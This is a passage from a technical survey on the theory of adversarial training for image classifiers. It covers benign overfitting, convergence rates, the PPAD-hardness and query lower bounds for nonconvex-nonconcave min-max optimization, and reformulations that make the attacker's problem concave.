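Mianjy and Arora trained networks with 100 ReLUs to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart. On an ordinarily trained network, an ℓ2 PGD attack with a budget of 2 produced a robust error of 0.3% when it used the logistic loss and 25.6% when it used the reflected loss. Under the reflected attack, the error was 3.4% after adversarial training with the logistic attack and 0.8% after adversarial training with the reflected attack. The choice of loss made little difference on CIFAR-10, where, with a budget of 8/255 and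 16 attack steps in training, accuracy under PGD was 48.9% with the usual loss and 48.8% with a multi-class version of the reflected loss.

### Benign overfitting

Assuming separable data excludes label noise, the case where fitting the training set perfectly could do the most harm. A model shows benign overfitting if it fits every training label, including wrong ones, and still has nearly the lowest possible test error. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) proved that this can happen under attack. The data form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, and a small share p of the labels is wrong. The network has one hidden layer with smooth or ReLU-type units, and the attack is exact with an ℓ2 budget.

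After enough steps, the robust training error is zero and the robust training loss is below any chosen target. If the budget is small enough relative to ‖μ‖, the robust test error exceeds p by at most

2 exp(−cλ‖μ‖²(‖μ‖√(n/d)/C − ε/‖μ‖)²),

where c and C are constants and λ describes the shape of the clusters. More data or better-separated clusters therefore reduce the excess error, and a larger budget increases it.

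The proof relies on having far more input dimensions than examples, so that the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another and the network can fit a wrong label with little effect on its outputs for other inputs. After the first gradient step, the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, no example dominates the updates, and the weights keep making progress in a fixed direction despite the few wrong labels, as in the proof of Mianjy and Arora. The weights can grow without limit, so the proof does not require them to stay near initialisation.

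The condition on dimension is demanding because d must be at least a constant times n², and n² is 2.5 billion for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The paper's experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the theorem's conditions. With 100 examples, dimensions from 500 to 1,500 and 10% wrong labels, the robust training loss went to zero and the robust test error approached 10%. These results do not contradict robust overfitting on photographs, because those data are very different and have far more examples than dimensions.

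Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extended the analysis to a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses an attention mechanism to decide how much weight each patch gets. In their data, one patch contains a signal that identifies the class and the others contain random noise. They again assume an exact attack and a very high dimension, and the result depends on the budget:

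- *Small budgets*, up to about ‖μ‖/log h, where ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal and h is the size of the attention layer. The attention mechanism learns to favour the signal patch, and training proceeds much as it would without an attacker.
- *Moderate budgets*, up to about ‖μ‖. The perturbations cancel the updates to the attention mechanism, so it keeps giving all patches nearly equal weight. The network then behaves like a linear model and needs more training steps.

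In both cases the robust training loss approaches zero and the robust test error is exponentially small in (‖μ‖/σ)²(1 − ε/‖μ‖)², where σ is the noise level. "Overfitting" means something milder here than in the previous theorem, because the data contain no wrong labels and a linear classifier can separate the classes. In the moderate case, the theorem guarantees robustness after the distinctive part of the architecture has stopped learning, which is a reason for caution about what such proofs explain.

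### Convergence rates and exact dynamics

A proof that training converges may have little practical relevance if the rate is very slow. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) gives an example with two ReLUs and two training inputs, −1 and 1, with opposite labels, trained by ordinary gradient descent without attacks. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both inputs. Once the network classifies both inputs correctly, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but for almost all starting weights the remaining gap shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

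The boundary's position is a ratio. The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like ln t. For one range of starting weights, the gap is at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4αt)). With a step size α of 0.3, this lower bound is 0.011 after a million steps and still 0.006 after a trillion. Ordinary training can therefore produce robustness too slowly to be useful, even in a tiny network. The theorem does not apply to adversarial training, which penalises a boundary that lies within the budget of a training input.

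For linear models, theory can predict the whole course of adversarial training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* studies models whose loss depends on the input only through a single weighted sum, trained by SGD with a fresh example at each step. The examples come from one or two Gaussian clusters. The worst-case attack can be computed exactly because the inner problem reduces to choosing one number between −1 and 1. As the dimension grows, the robust loss during training concentrates around the solution of a system of differential equations.

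With squared error and a single cluster, adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a penalty on large weights that both adjust during training. The paper also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser, even when the labels contain no noise. In ordinary noiseless least squares, the best weights fit every example exactly, so each example's gradient is zero there. Under attack, every example has a positive loss at any nonzero weights, so the gradients from individual examples generally keep moving SGD away from the minimiser. Non-convexity cannot be the cause, because the model is linear.

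The table lists each result's assumptions and guarantees. "Loss under the training attack" equals the robust loss only if that attack is exact.

| Result | Network | Data | Attack in training | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2019 | Deep, ReLU, very wide, near starting weights | Any training set whose differently labelled inputs stay apart under attack | Any within the budget | Loss under the training attack close to the best robust loss nearby |
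| Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020 | One hidden layer, ReLU, very wide, near starting weights | Well-separated training inputs | Any within the budget | Low loss under the training attack |
| Li and Telgarsky, 2023 | One hidden layer, ReLU, near starting weights | Two classes, any distribution | Exact | Robust test loss approaches the optimum |
| Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022 | One hidden layer, ReLU, within a fixed distance of starting weights | Any on the unit sphere | Any or none | Robust error of at least 90% |
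| Mianjy and Arora, 2023 | One hidden layer, leaky ReLU, any width | Linearly separable with margin above ε | PGD on the reflected loss | Few β-effective attacks; low robust error if the model is linear |
| Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024 | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU-type | Two noisy clusters, dimension far above sample size | Exact | Zero robust training error; robust test error near the label-noise rate |
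| Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026 | Simplified vision transformer | One signal patch among noise patches, very high dimension | Exact | Low robust training loss and test error |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2026 | Two ReLUs | Two points | None | Distance to the boundary approaches its optimum like 1/ln t |
| *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, 2026 | Linear predictor | One or two Gaussian clusters | Exact | Predicts the robust loss throughout training |

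## Non-convex and non-concave together: how hard the min-max problem is in the worst case

The proofs in the previous section rely on special assumptions, such as a very wide network, separable data or an exact attack. In ordinary non-convex minimisation, gradient descent is guaranteed to approach a stationary point at a known rate without such assumptions, provided the function is smooth and bounded below. Between 2020 and 2026, complexity theorists proved that min-max problems have no comparable guarantee when the loss is non-convex in one player's variables and non-concave in the other's. Their theorems concern a particular kind of solution, which may differ from what practitioners want.

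### What counts as a solution

Let the learner choose θ to lower f(θ, δ) and the attacker choose δ to raise it. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) distinguish several kinds of solution. Three of them matter here:

- At a *global min-max point* (θ*, δ*), θ* has the lowest possible robust loss and δ* is a worst perturbation for it. A continuous loss on closed and bounded sets always has such a point, but finding it is NP-hard in general.
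- At a *local min-max point*, δ* is a local maximum of the loss for θ*, and no small change in θ* helps the learner once the attacker has responded. The response may be any move of length up to r from δ*, and the condition must hold for every small enough r.
- At a *first-order stationary point*, neither player can improve to first order by moving alone. To accuracy ε, this means ∇_θ f·(θ − θ′) ≤ ε and ∇_δ f·(δ′ − δ) ≤ ε for all allowed θ′ and δ′.

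For the loss −θ² + 5θδ − δ², the point (0, 0) is a local min-max point but not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If δ stayed at 0, the loss would be −θ², and the learner could lower it by moving θ in either direction. But the attacker's best response to θ is δ = 2.5θ, which makes the loss 5.25θ², so the learner should stay at θ = 0.

Every local min-max point of a differentiable loss is stationary, but a global min-max point may be neither local nor stationary. In the earlier game with f = (θ − δ)² on [−1, 1]², the robust loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the worst perturbations are δ = 1 and δ = −1. So (0, 1) is a global min-max point, but it is not stationary, because the gradient in θ is −2 and a learner who took δ as fixed would increase θ. The game has no local min-max point, because its stationary points are exactly the pairs with θ = δ, where any change in δ raises the loss. At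 one of these, (1, 1), the current loss is 0 but the robust loss is 4, the highest possible.

Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2021) give another example in *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain*: the function θδ − δ³/3, with δ between −2 and 2. Its only stationary point is (0, 0), where the robust loss is 8/3, whereas the lowest robust loss is 2/3, at θ = 1. They argue that the robust loss is the better measure, because most applications aim to minimise it.

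Complexity theorists nevertheless study stationary points, for two reasons. First, a proof that stationary points are hard to find also covers local min-max points, which satisfy a stricter condition. Second, a smooth loss on a box always has a stationary point. This follows from Brouwer's theorem, which says that every continuous map from a box to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the map does not move. The map that moves both players one gradient step, and returns them to the box if they leave it, is continuous, and its fixed points are stationary points of the loss.

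### Gradient descent-ascent

The natural way to look for a stationary point is gradient descent-ascent (GDA), which applies that map repeatedly. It can fail even on f = θδ, whose only stationary point is (0, 0). With step size α, GDA moves (θ, δ) to (θ − αδ, δ + αθ), and the squared distance from the solution becomes

(θ − αδ)² + (δ + αθ)² = (1 + α²)(θ² + δ²).

With α = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so in 100 steps the distance grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the players spiral outwards for every positive step size.

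The method causes this failure, because the problem itself is easy. The function θδ is linear in each variable, so it is convex in θ and concave in δ. For continuous convex-concave losses on closed, bounded convex sets, a minimax theorem guarantees that the value is the same whichever player moves first.

The extragradient method fixes this failure by taking a trial step, computing the gradients there, then going back and using those gradients for the real step. On θδ, each full step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − α² + α⁴. With α = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is 0.61 times its starting value. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) describes geometric convergence on such games for this method and for optimistic gradient descent, which uses the previous gradient to estimate the next. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) derives a rate for extragradient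 when the trial step and the real step have different sizes.

In some non-concave problems it also helps to let the attacker move faster. On −θ² + 5θδ − δ², when both players use a step size of 0.1, GDA's distance from (0, 0) grows by about 10% per step on average. If the learner's step size is 0.01 instead, the distance shrinks by about 8% per step. Jin and colleagues proved more generally that, with very small steps and an attacker who moves ever faster than the learner, the points where GDA can stably settle are the local min-max points, apart from degenerate cases. The function θδ is degenerate because it has no curvature in δ, and a faster attacker does not stop the spiral.

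Adversarial training with PGD also gives the attacker several steps per weight update, although it restarts the attack each time. The result covers only where GDA can settle, not whether it will get there or how long that would take.

### The cost of each class of problem

Theorists measure how hard a problem is by the number of queries needed to solve it, where each query returns the loss and its gradients at a chosen point. The table gives this number for accuracy ε in d dimensions. All four rows assume a smooth loss. They use somewhat different measures of accuracy, so only the growth rates are comparable.

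| Loss | What a method can find | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Convex in θ, concave in δ | A nearly optimal global solution | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Non-convex in θ, no attacker | A stationary point | Order 1/ε² |
| Non-convex in θ, concave in δ | Weights close to a stationary point of the robust loss | Order 1/ε³, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Non-convex in θ, non-concave in δ | A stationary point for both players | Exponential in d, if ε shrinks like a power of 1/d |

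The first, second and fourth rows come from Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*. For the third row, Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, proved that order 1/ε³ queries are unavoidable for methods that leave a coordinate at zero until some gradient has been nonzero there. Their hard function is a chain of learner coordinates, each of which becomes active only after information has passed through a block of attacker coordinates. This multiplies the number of queries needed for minimisation by a factor of order 1/ε. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about 1,000 times as many queries, compared with 100 times for minimisation. With noisy gradients, these factors are 1,000,000 and 10,000.

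The third class remains tractable because the attacker's problem is concave. A method can solve that problem to any accuracy, estimate the robust loss and its slope, and then treat the learner's problem as minimising a weakly convex function. This approach does not work in general when the attacker's problem is not concave.

### PPAD

The first evidence for the last row came from PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, but where the proof that one exists gives no fast way to find it.

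The defining problem is called End-of-a-Line. It involves a huge set of points, some joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. Short programs compute the next and previous points from any given point. Given a point where a line starts, the task is to find any other point where a line starts or stops. One must exist, because a line that starts in a finite set has to stop somewhere. But if each point's name has 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ points, and following the line could take almost that many steps.

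PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated quickly into End-of-a-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding Brouwer fixed points and finding Nash equilibria are both PPAD-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists.

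Finding a stationary point of a smooth min-max problem is in PPAD because such points are Brouwer fixed points. Stationary points of a minimisation problem are fixed points too, but they are easier to find. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, explain the difference by following paths on which each move improves the mover's own outcome. In minimisation, the loss falls with every move, so it measures progress and the path cannot return to an earlier point. When one player lowers the loss and the other raises it, the same values can recur and the path can form a cycle, as best responses do in the squared-distance game.

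### From linked constraints to separate ones

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete, and that any query-based method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. But the hard problems in their proofs constrain the two players jointly, requiring δ to stay close to θ. In robust training, the attacker's budget does not depend on the weights, so these theorems do not apply.

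The link between the players turned out to carry much of the difficulty. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, gave a simpler proof using losses of the form

f(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)·F(θ),

where F assigns a direction to each point. The attacker's gradient is −F(θ). The learner's gradient is F(θ) plus a term proportional to θ − δ, which is small when the constraint keeps the players together. Gradient steps then move both players in the direction −F(θ). Unlike the gradient of a single function, F can circulate, and finding a point where it comes to rest is PPAD-hard. The proof works even when f is quadratic in θ and linear in δ. That is a non-convex-concave problem, which is tractable when the players have separate constraints.

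Bernasconi and Castiglioni removed the link between the players' choices in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026). They proved that finding approximate stationary points is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses freely from a box. The required accuracy and the smoothness constant need only be polynomial in the dimension.

Their theorem assumes that PPAD contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. It leaves open whether a method could use few queries if it did a great deal of computation between them. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues proved that exponentially many queries are necessary, however much computing power the method has and whether or not PPAD is hard. Access to second derivatives, or to derivatives of any fixed order, does not help.

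Two papers from June 2026 show that min-max optimization is hard even when the loss is a quadratic polynomial. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* independently proved that the quadratic problem is PPAD-complete.

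Min-max problems can be hard even when each player controls a single variable. For this case, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) proves that deterministic methods need order 1/√ε queries to reach accuracy ε, so two more decimal digits of accuracy take about ten times as many queries. By contrast, convex-concave problems in a fixed dimension need only order log(1/ε) queries, up to powers of the logarithm.

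### How the 2026 proofs work

Proofs that equilibria are hard to find usually make one player imitate the other. That fails in a min-max problem, because if one player gains by reducing the distance between them, the other gains by increasing it. Bernasconi and Castiglioni make use of this conflict instead:

1. They start from a puzzle called Pure-Circuit, a network of logic gates whose wires may form loops. Each wire must carry 0, 1 or an undefined value, and every gate's rule must hold. A consistent assignment always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.
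2. Each wire gets a block of learner variables and a block of attacker variables. The wire carries 1 if the two blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close together.
3. For each wire, the loss contains a product s·H. The signal s is a smooth function of the gate's inputs and gives the value that the wire should carry. H depends only on the wire's own variables, and its job is to keep the blocks apart when s = 1.
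4. Moving a wire's variables also changes the signals of the gates that read it, which adds an unwanted term to the gradients. To cancel this term, the proof makes n copies of the variables and adds Mᵢ times the squared distance between the blocks in copy i. The numbers Mᵢ form an evenly spaced grid from negative to positive. The unwanted term grows at most like log n, while the grid's range grows like n, so in some copies the two nearly cancel.
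5. Brouwer's theorem implies that H cannot always keep the blocks apart. The proof therefore chooses H so that wherever the blocks stay together despite s = 1, their position solves a second PPAD-hard problem.

Every stationary point therefore gives a solution either to the circuit or to the problem embedded in it, so an algorithm that found stationary points quickly would also quickly solve one of two PPAD-hard problems.

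For the query bound, Bernasconi and colleagues added gates whose rule an algorithm can learn only by evaluating them, and encoded a Brouwer fixed-point problem in H. Each query to the resulting loss requires only polynomially many gate evaluations. A method that needed few queries to the loss would therefore find Brouwer fixed points with few gate evaluations, which Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis showed in 1989 to be impossible.

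### Does this explain the difficulty of adversarial training?

Bernasconi and Castiglioni present their theorem as a fundamental reason why practitioners have trouble training adversarial systems. That inference needs several premises beyond the fact that a neural network's robust loss is non-convex in the weights and non-concave in the perturbations.

The theorems do not show that trained networks resemble the worst case. They prove that every fast method fails on some loss, but the losses in the proofs encode logic circuits, and nothing suggests that photographs and networks produce such losses. The number of variables also differs greatly. With the constants in the May 2026 proof, each player has more than 10⁶⁴ variables, while an attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. Smaller hard examples may exist, because a proof about growth rates does not need small constants, but the theorem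 gives no figure for networks of realistic size. The quadratic result weakens the objection that only elaborate functions are hard, but it does not show that the quadratics in its proof resemble a network's loss.

The theorems also assume a smooth loss, which ReLU networks lack. Dropping this assumption does not make the worst case easier, because a wider class of functions that includes the smooth ones is at least as hard. Without smoothness, a stationary point may not even exist. For example, two ReLUs can compute the loss |θ − δ|, which has no stationary point on [−1, 1]². If θ and δ differ, the learner can lower the loss by moving θ toward δ, and if they are equal, the attacker can raise it by moving δ away from θ.

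In robust training, each perturbation affects the loss on only one example. An attack on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has about 154 million variables, but with the weights fixed it splits into 50,000 separate problems. The hard losses lack this structure because their terms link the attacker's variables across the whole circuit. Separation makes attacks much more practical, but it cannot make every case easy, because a training set may consist of a single example. These theorems do not establish whether the 2026 proofs can be adapted to the losses that a network of moderate size produces on ordinary data.

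Practitioners want a low robust loss, and a stationary point for both players may not provide one. The premise that they need such a point is the weakest in the argument. In the squared-distance game, some stationary points have the highest possible robust loss. In the example of Ostrovskii and colleagues, the learner's best choice, θ = 1, is not part of any stationary point. A method can therefore succeed at robust training without solving the problem in the theorems.

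The earlier convergence proof for losses with kinks assumed an exact attack. Jin and colleagues show that if the attack instead comes within τ of the highest loss at every step, that proof's bound on the squared gradient of the smoothed robust loss E gains a term of 4Lτ, where L is the smoothness constant. An imperfect attack therefore does limited damage to the learner's guarantee if the loss it reaches is nearly the highest. The inner problem remains an obstacle because it is NP-hard by itself in the worst case.

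A small enough budget can remove that obstacle. Ostrovskii and colleagues replace the loss by its Taylor approximation in δ, which an attacker can maximise exactly if it is constant, linear or quadratic. They prove that order 1/ε² queries suffice if the Euclidean diameter of the set of allowed perturbations is at most of order ε. A quadratic approximation allows a larger diameter, of order ε^(2/3), but the number of queries rises to order 1/ε^(13/3). They name adversarial training as an application, because its perturbations must be too small to notice.

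The budgets in common use are probably too large for this theorem. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on 3,072 colour values changes each value by at most about 3% of its range, but two allowed perturbations can be as far as 2 × (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance. A linear approximation of the loss was also a poor guide to the worst case at that budget. FGSM maximises this approximation exactly under an ℓ∞ budget, yet the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM had zero accuracy under PGD.

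### What the theorems rule out

Even so, the query theorem shows that no gradient method can be guaranteed to find approximate stationary points of every smooth min-max loss using a number of queries polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε. The general tool that Razaviyayn and colleagues found missing in 2020 therefore cannot have this guarantee. Reading the loss from its formula instead of querying it does not make the general problem solvable in polynomial time either, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

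A convergence proof for adversarial training must therefore use some property that general smooth losses lack, or establish convergence to a different kind of solution. The proofs in the previous section do this. Another option is to modify the inner problem to make it concave.

The theorems rule out less at moderate accuracy because they require ε to shrink as the dimension grows. Bernasconi and colleagues leave open whether some method needs only polynomially many queries for each fixed ε. Such a method might still be impractical. If it needed d^(1/ε) queries for d variables, a problem with 3,072 variables and an accuracy of 0.1 would require about 10³⁵ queries.

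## Changing the problem so that it can be analysed

Theorists can avoid the worst-case theorems by studying a related problem without one of the properties that make robust training difficult. A proof about the replacement is useful only if solving it also produces a network that resists attack, so each change below has a drawback.

### A penalty on distance makes the inner problem concave

Standard robust training lets the attacker move anywhere within the budget for free. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* charges for distance instead. With a squared Euclidean charge, the inner problem becomes

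maximise over δ: ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²,

where γ sets the price of distance and δ has no hard limit. The learner minimises the average of these penalised maxima.

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most L_xx. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most L_xx in any direction, and subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature of γ. If γ exceeds L_xx, the penalised loss curves downwards at a rate of at least μ = γ − L_xx everywhere, which makes it *strongly concave*. It then has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent reduces the distance to it by at least a fixed factor per step.

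For example, let the loss on a one-dimensional input be δ + 2.5δ², which has curvature 5. With γ = 6, the penalised loss is δ − 0.5δ², so μ = 1 and the best attack is δ = 1. With γ = 4, it is δ + 0.5δ², which grows without limit, so there is no best attack.

Strong concavity also removes the kinks that the maximum would otherwise create:

1. Let δ₁ be the best attack on the weights θ₁. The gradient of the penalised loss with respect to δ is zero there.
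2. If the weights change to θ₂, that gradient becomes at most L_xθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, where L_xθ bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the weights.
3. On a strongly concave function, a point with a gradient of size g lies within g/μ of the maximum. The best attack therefore moves by at most (L_xθ/μ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.
4. This is the condition for smoothness from the earlier discussion of kinks, with C = L_xθ/μ. The penalised robust loss is therefore smooth with constant L_θθ + L_θx·L_xθ/μ.

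The table continues the example, with L_θθ = 1 and L_θx = L_xθ = 2 as illustrative values.

| Price γ | μ | Best attack δ | Smoothness constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | none | none |
| 5.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 41 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Because smoothness is restored, the descent lemma applies again. The paper proves that SGD approaches stationary points of the penalised loss at the same rate as in ordinary non-convex training. If each attack stops within τ of the highest penalised loss, the bound on the average squared gradient includes an extra term, 2L_θx²τ/μ, which more training does not reduce. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 6, that term is 0.08.

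A large penalty γ restricts the attacker to small perturbations. At the best attack, the gradient of the loss equals γδ, so the perturbation's length is the gradient's length divided by γ. The loss in the example gets steeper without limit, but suppose a network's loss has an input gradient whose length never exceeds 1 and a curvature that can reach 5. Every γ above 5 then produces perturbations shorter than 0.2. Representing a stronger attacker requires a γ below 5, where the attacker's objective is no longer guaranteed to be concave.

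The penalised loss also gives an upper bound for an attacker with a hard Euclidean budget ε. Any allowed perturbation costs at most γε²/2, so

robust loss ≤ average penalised loss + γε²/2.

In the example with ε = 0.1, the worst loss is 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125. The bound gives 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.125 with γ = 15, but 0.5 + 0.03 = 0.53 with γ = 6, so it is tight only when γ is matched to ε. The bound also holds for a more flexible attacker, who must keep the average squared length of the perturbations below ε² but may perturb some examples more than others.

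The theorem applies only to networks with smooth hidden units, which rules out ReLUs, so the paper used exponential linear units in its MNIST network. At the chosen γ, the penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The trained network was at least 99% accurate on unaltered digits. It resisted small attacks at least as well as networks trained with FGSM or PGD under a Euclidean budget, but did worse than them against large perturbations. The paper also extends its upper bound to unseen data, but states that the added sampling error may be too large for security-critical use.

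### Proofs that assume concavity

Some convergence proofs keep the hard budget and assume that the loss is already strongly concave within it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, combine this assumption with a test of how well an attack has converged. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is the largest gain that any allowed move could bring if the loss were linear around the current attack. For an ℓ∞ budget it equals

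ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g,

where g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked input. With g = (2, −1), ε = 0.3 and δ = (0.3, 0.1), the FOSC is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The first coordinate is already at its best limit, and moving the second from 0.1 to −0.3 would gain the remaining 0.4.

If the loss is concave, it never rises above its linear approximation, so the loss the attack reaches is within the FOSC of the maximum. Without concavity, an FOSC of zero shows only that the attack is at a stationary point. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the attack that ended at δ = 1 has an FOSC of zero, although it reached only half the maximum loss. The attack that stayed on the flat stretch at δ = 0 also has an FOSC of zero.

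The theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the robust loss by a term that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of training steps, plus 2L_θx²τ/μ, where τ is the largest FOSC allowed in training. This has the same form as the bound for the penalised problem, but here the concavity constant μ is an assumption. Wang and colleagues justify it by citing the penalty formulation, where the concavity comes from a penalty term that their own objective lacks.

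Standard networks violate the assumption that the loss is strongly concave in the input. Cross-entropy is convex in the network's scores, and the scores of a ReLU network are linear in the input wherever no unit switches on or off, so the loss is convex in the input throughout each such region. Experiments by Mądry and colleagues also suggest that the assumption fails. They found distant perturbations with similar losses and lower losses between them, which is impossible for a strongly concave function.

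The FOSC is still a useful diagnostic, because attacks with a lower FOSC caused more errors on CIFAR-10. The FOSC also led to a training schedule that stops each attack early at the start of training and requires better convergence later. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test photographs classified correctly at a budget of 8/255. C&W is an attack that targets the margin.

| Network | Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
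|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | PGD | 66.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| 8 layers | FOSC schedule | 72.2 | 42.4 | 37.3 |
| Wide residual network | PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide residual network | FOSC schedule | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

The schedule gained 2.4 to 2.9 points against PGD but at most 1 point against C&W. The theorem does not predict any gain, because its bound gets worse when early attacks are weak.

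*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses the same concavity assumption to analyse an attack that needs less computation. The attack computes the gradient through the whole network m times. After each computation it updates the perturbation n times, recalculating only the first layer's part of the gradient and reusing the rest. One error term in the paper's bound shrinks as the total number of updates, mn, grows, but another grows like (n − 1)² because the reused part of the gradient becomes outdated. The bound therefore suggests that too many updates between full gradient computations can do harm, and the experiments support this. The paper's assumptions also exclude ReLUs.

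### Choosing from a finite list of attacks

A different way to obtain concavity is to let the attacker choose from a short list. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, build the list for MNIST by running one attack towards each of the ten labels, much as BETA does. Let ℓ₀ to ℓ₉ be the resulting losses on one image. The largest of them equals

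max over t: t₀ℓ₀ + … + t₉ℓ₉, where the shares tⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1,

because the attacker does best by putting the whole share on the largest loss. This expression is linear in t and therefore concave, however complicated the network is.

The maximum can still have kinks. For example, |θ|, which has a kink at 0, is the maximum of (2t − 1)θ over t between 0 and 1. Subtracting a small penalty (λ/2)(t − ½)² makes the problem strongly concave in t, as the distance penalty did for δ. The maximum becomes 2θ²/λ when |θ| is below λ/4 and |θ| − λ/8 otherwise, so a parabola replaces the kink.

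With a penalty proportional to the target accuracy ε (not the attack budget), Nouiehed and colleagues find an approximate stationary point for both players in order 1/ε^3.5 gradient computations, up to a logarithmic factor. *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) lowered this to order 1/ε² when the maximum is over a finite list, matching the best possible rate for ordinary non-convex minimisation. A tenfold gain in accuracy then takes about 100 times as much computation, instead of about 3,200 times.

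One method ties the weights to an anchor that slowly follows them, which stops gradient descent-ascent from oscillating. Its faster convergence rate also requires that the iterates stay bounded and that, at the solutions, every attack outside the optimal mix has a strictly lower loss than those in it.

These rates apply to the list, not the full set of perturbations. The highest loss found by the ten gradient attacks is only a lower bound on the robust loss. The attacked images also depend on the weights, and because the attacks use projections and ReLUs, the ten losses are not smooth functions of the weights. Nouiehed and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between their theory and experiment, and they trained the network without the penalty on t.

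The table shows the percentage of MNIST test images that their network and three others classified correctly under a 40-step PGD attack.

| Training method | Training budget | Attack budget 0.2 | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.35 | 94.6 | 91.4 | 78.7 |
| TRADES | 0.35 | 94.4 | 92.7 | 85.7 |
| TRADES | 0.40 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Ten targeted attacks | 0.40 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 94.2 |

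The large gaps in the last column come mainly from differences in training budget. At the same budget, the new method beat TRADES by 0.1 to 1.0 points. A concave approximation can therefore work well in practice, but the experiment does not test the convergence theorem.

### Treating the attacker as a fixed algorithm

*Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (Fiez, Jin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the maximising attacker with one that runs a known algorithm A, such as K steps of gradient ascent, because exact maximisation is intractable in general. The learner then minimises ℓ(θ, x + A(θ), y), which is an ordinary function of the weights θ. If the attacker runs several algorithms and keeps the best result, the learner minimises the largest of several such functions.

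This makes the problem single-level if the learner differentiates through the attack, as Zuo and colleagues did for language models. If the loss and the algorithms are smooth, each function is smooth and their maximum is weakly convex, so the convergence argument for losses with kinks applies without an exact attack. Fiez and colleagues prove that SGD needs order 1/ε⁴ steps to reach accuracy ε, and that a faster method needs order 1/ε³ gradient computations when the algorithms are deterministic.

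The constants in these rates can grow exponentially with K, the number of steps in the attack. Let L be the smoothness constant of the loss and η the attacker's step size. Each step of gradient ascent can multiply the effect of a change in the weights by 1 + ηL, so the bound on how fast the final attack changes with the weights grows like (1 + ηL)^K. With ηL = 1, this is about 1,000 for ten steps and 10¹² for forty. If the loss were concave in the input, the bound would grow only in proportion to K. In an MNIST experiment, the measured gradients did not grow exponentially with K, so the worst-case constants appear to be larger than needed there.

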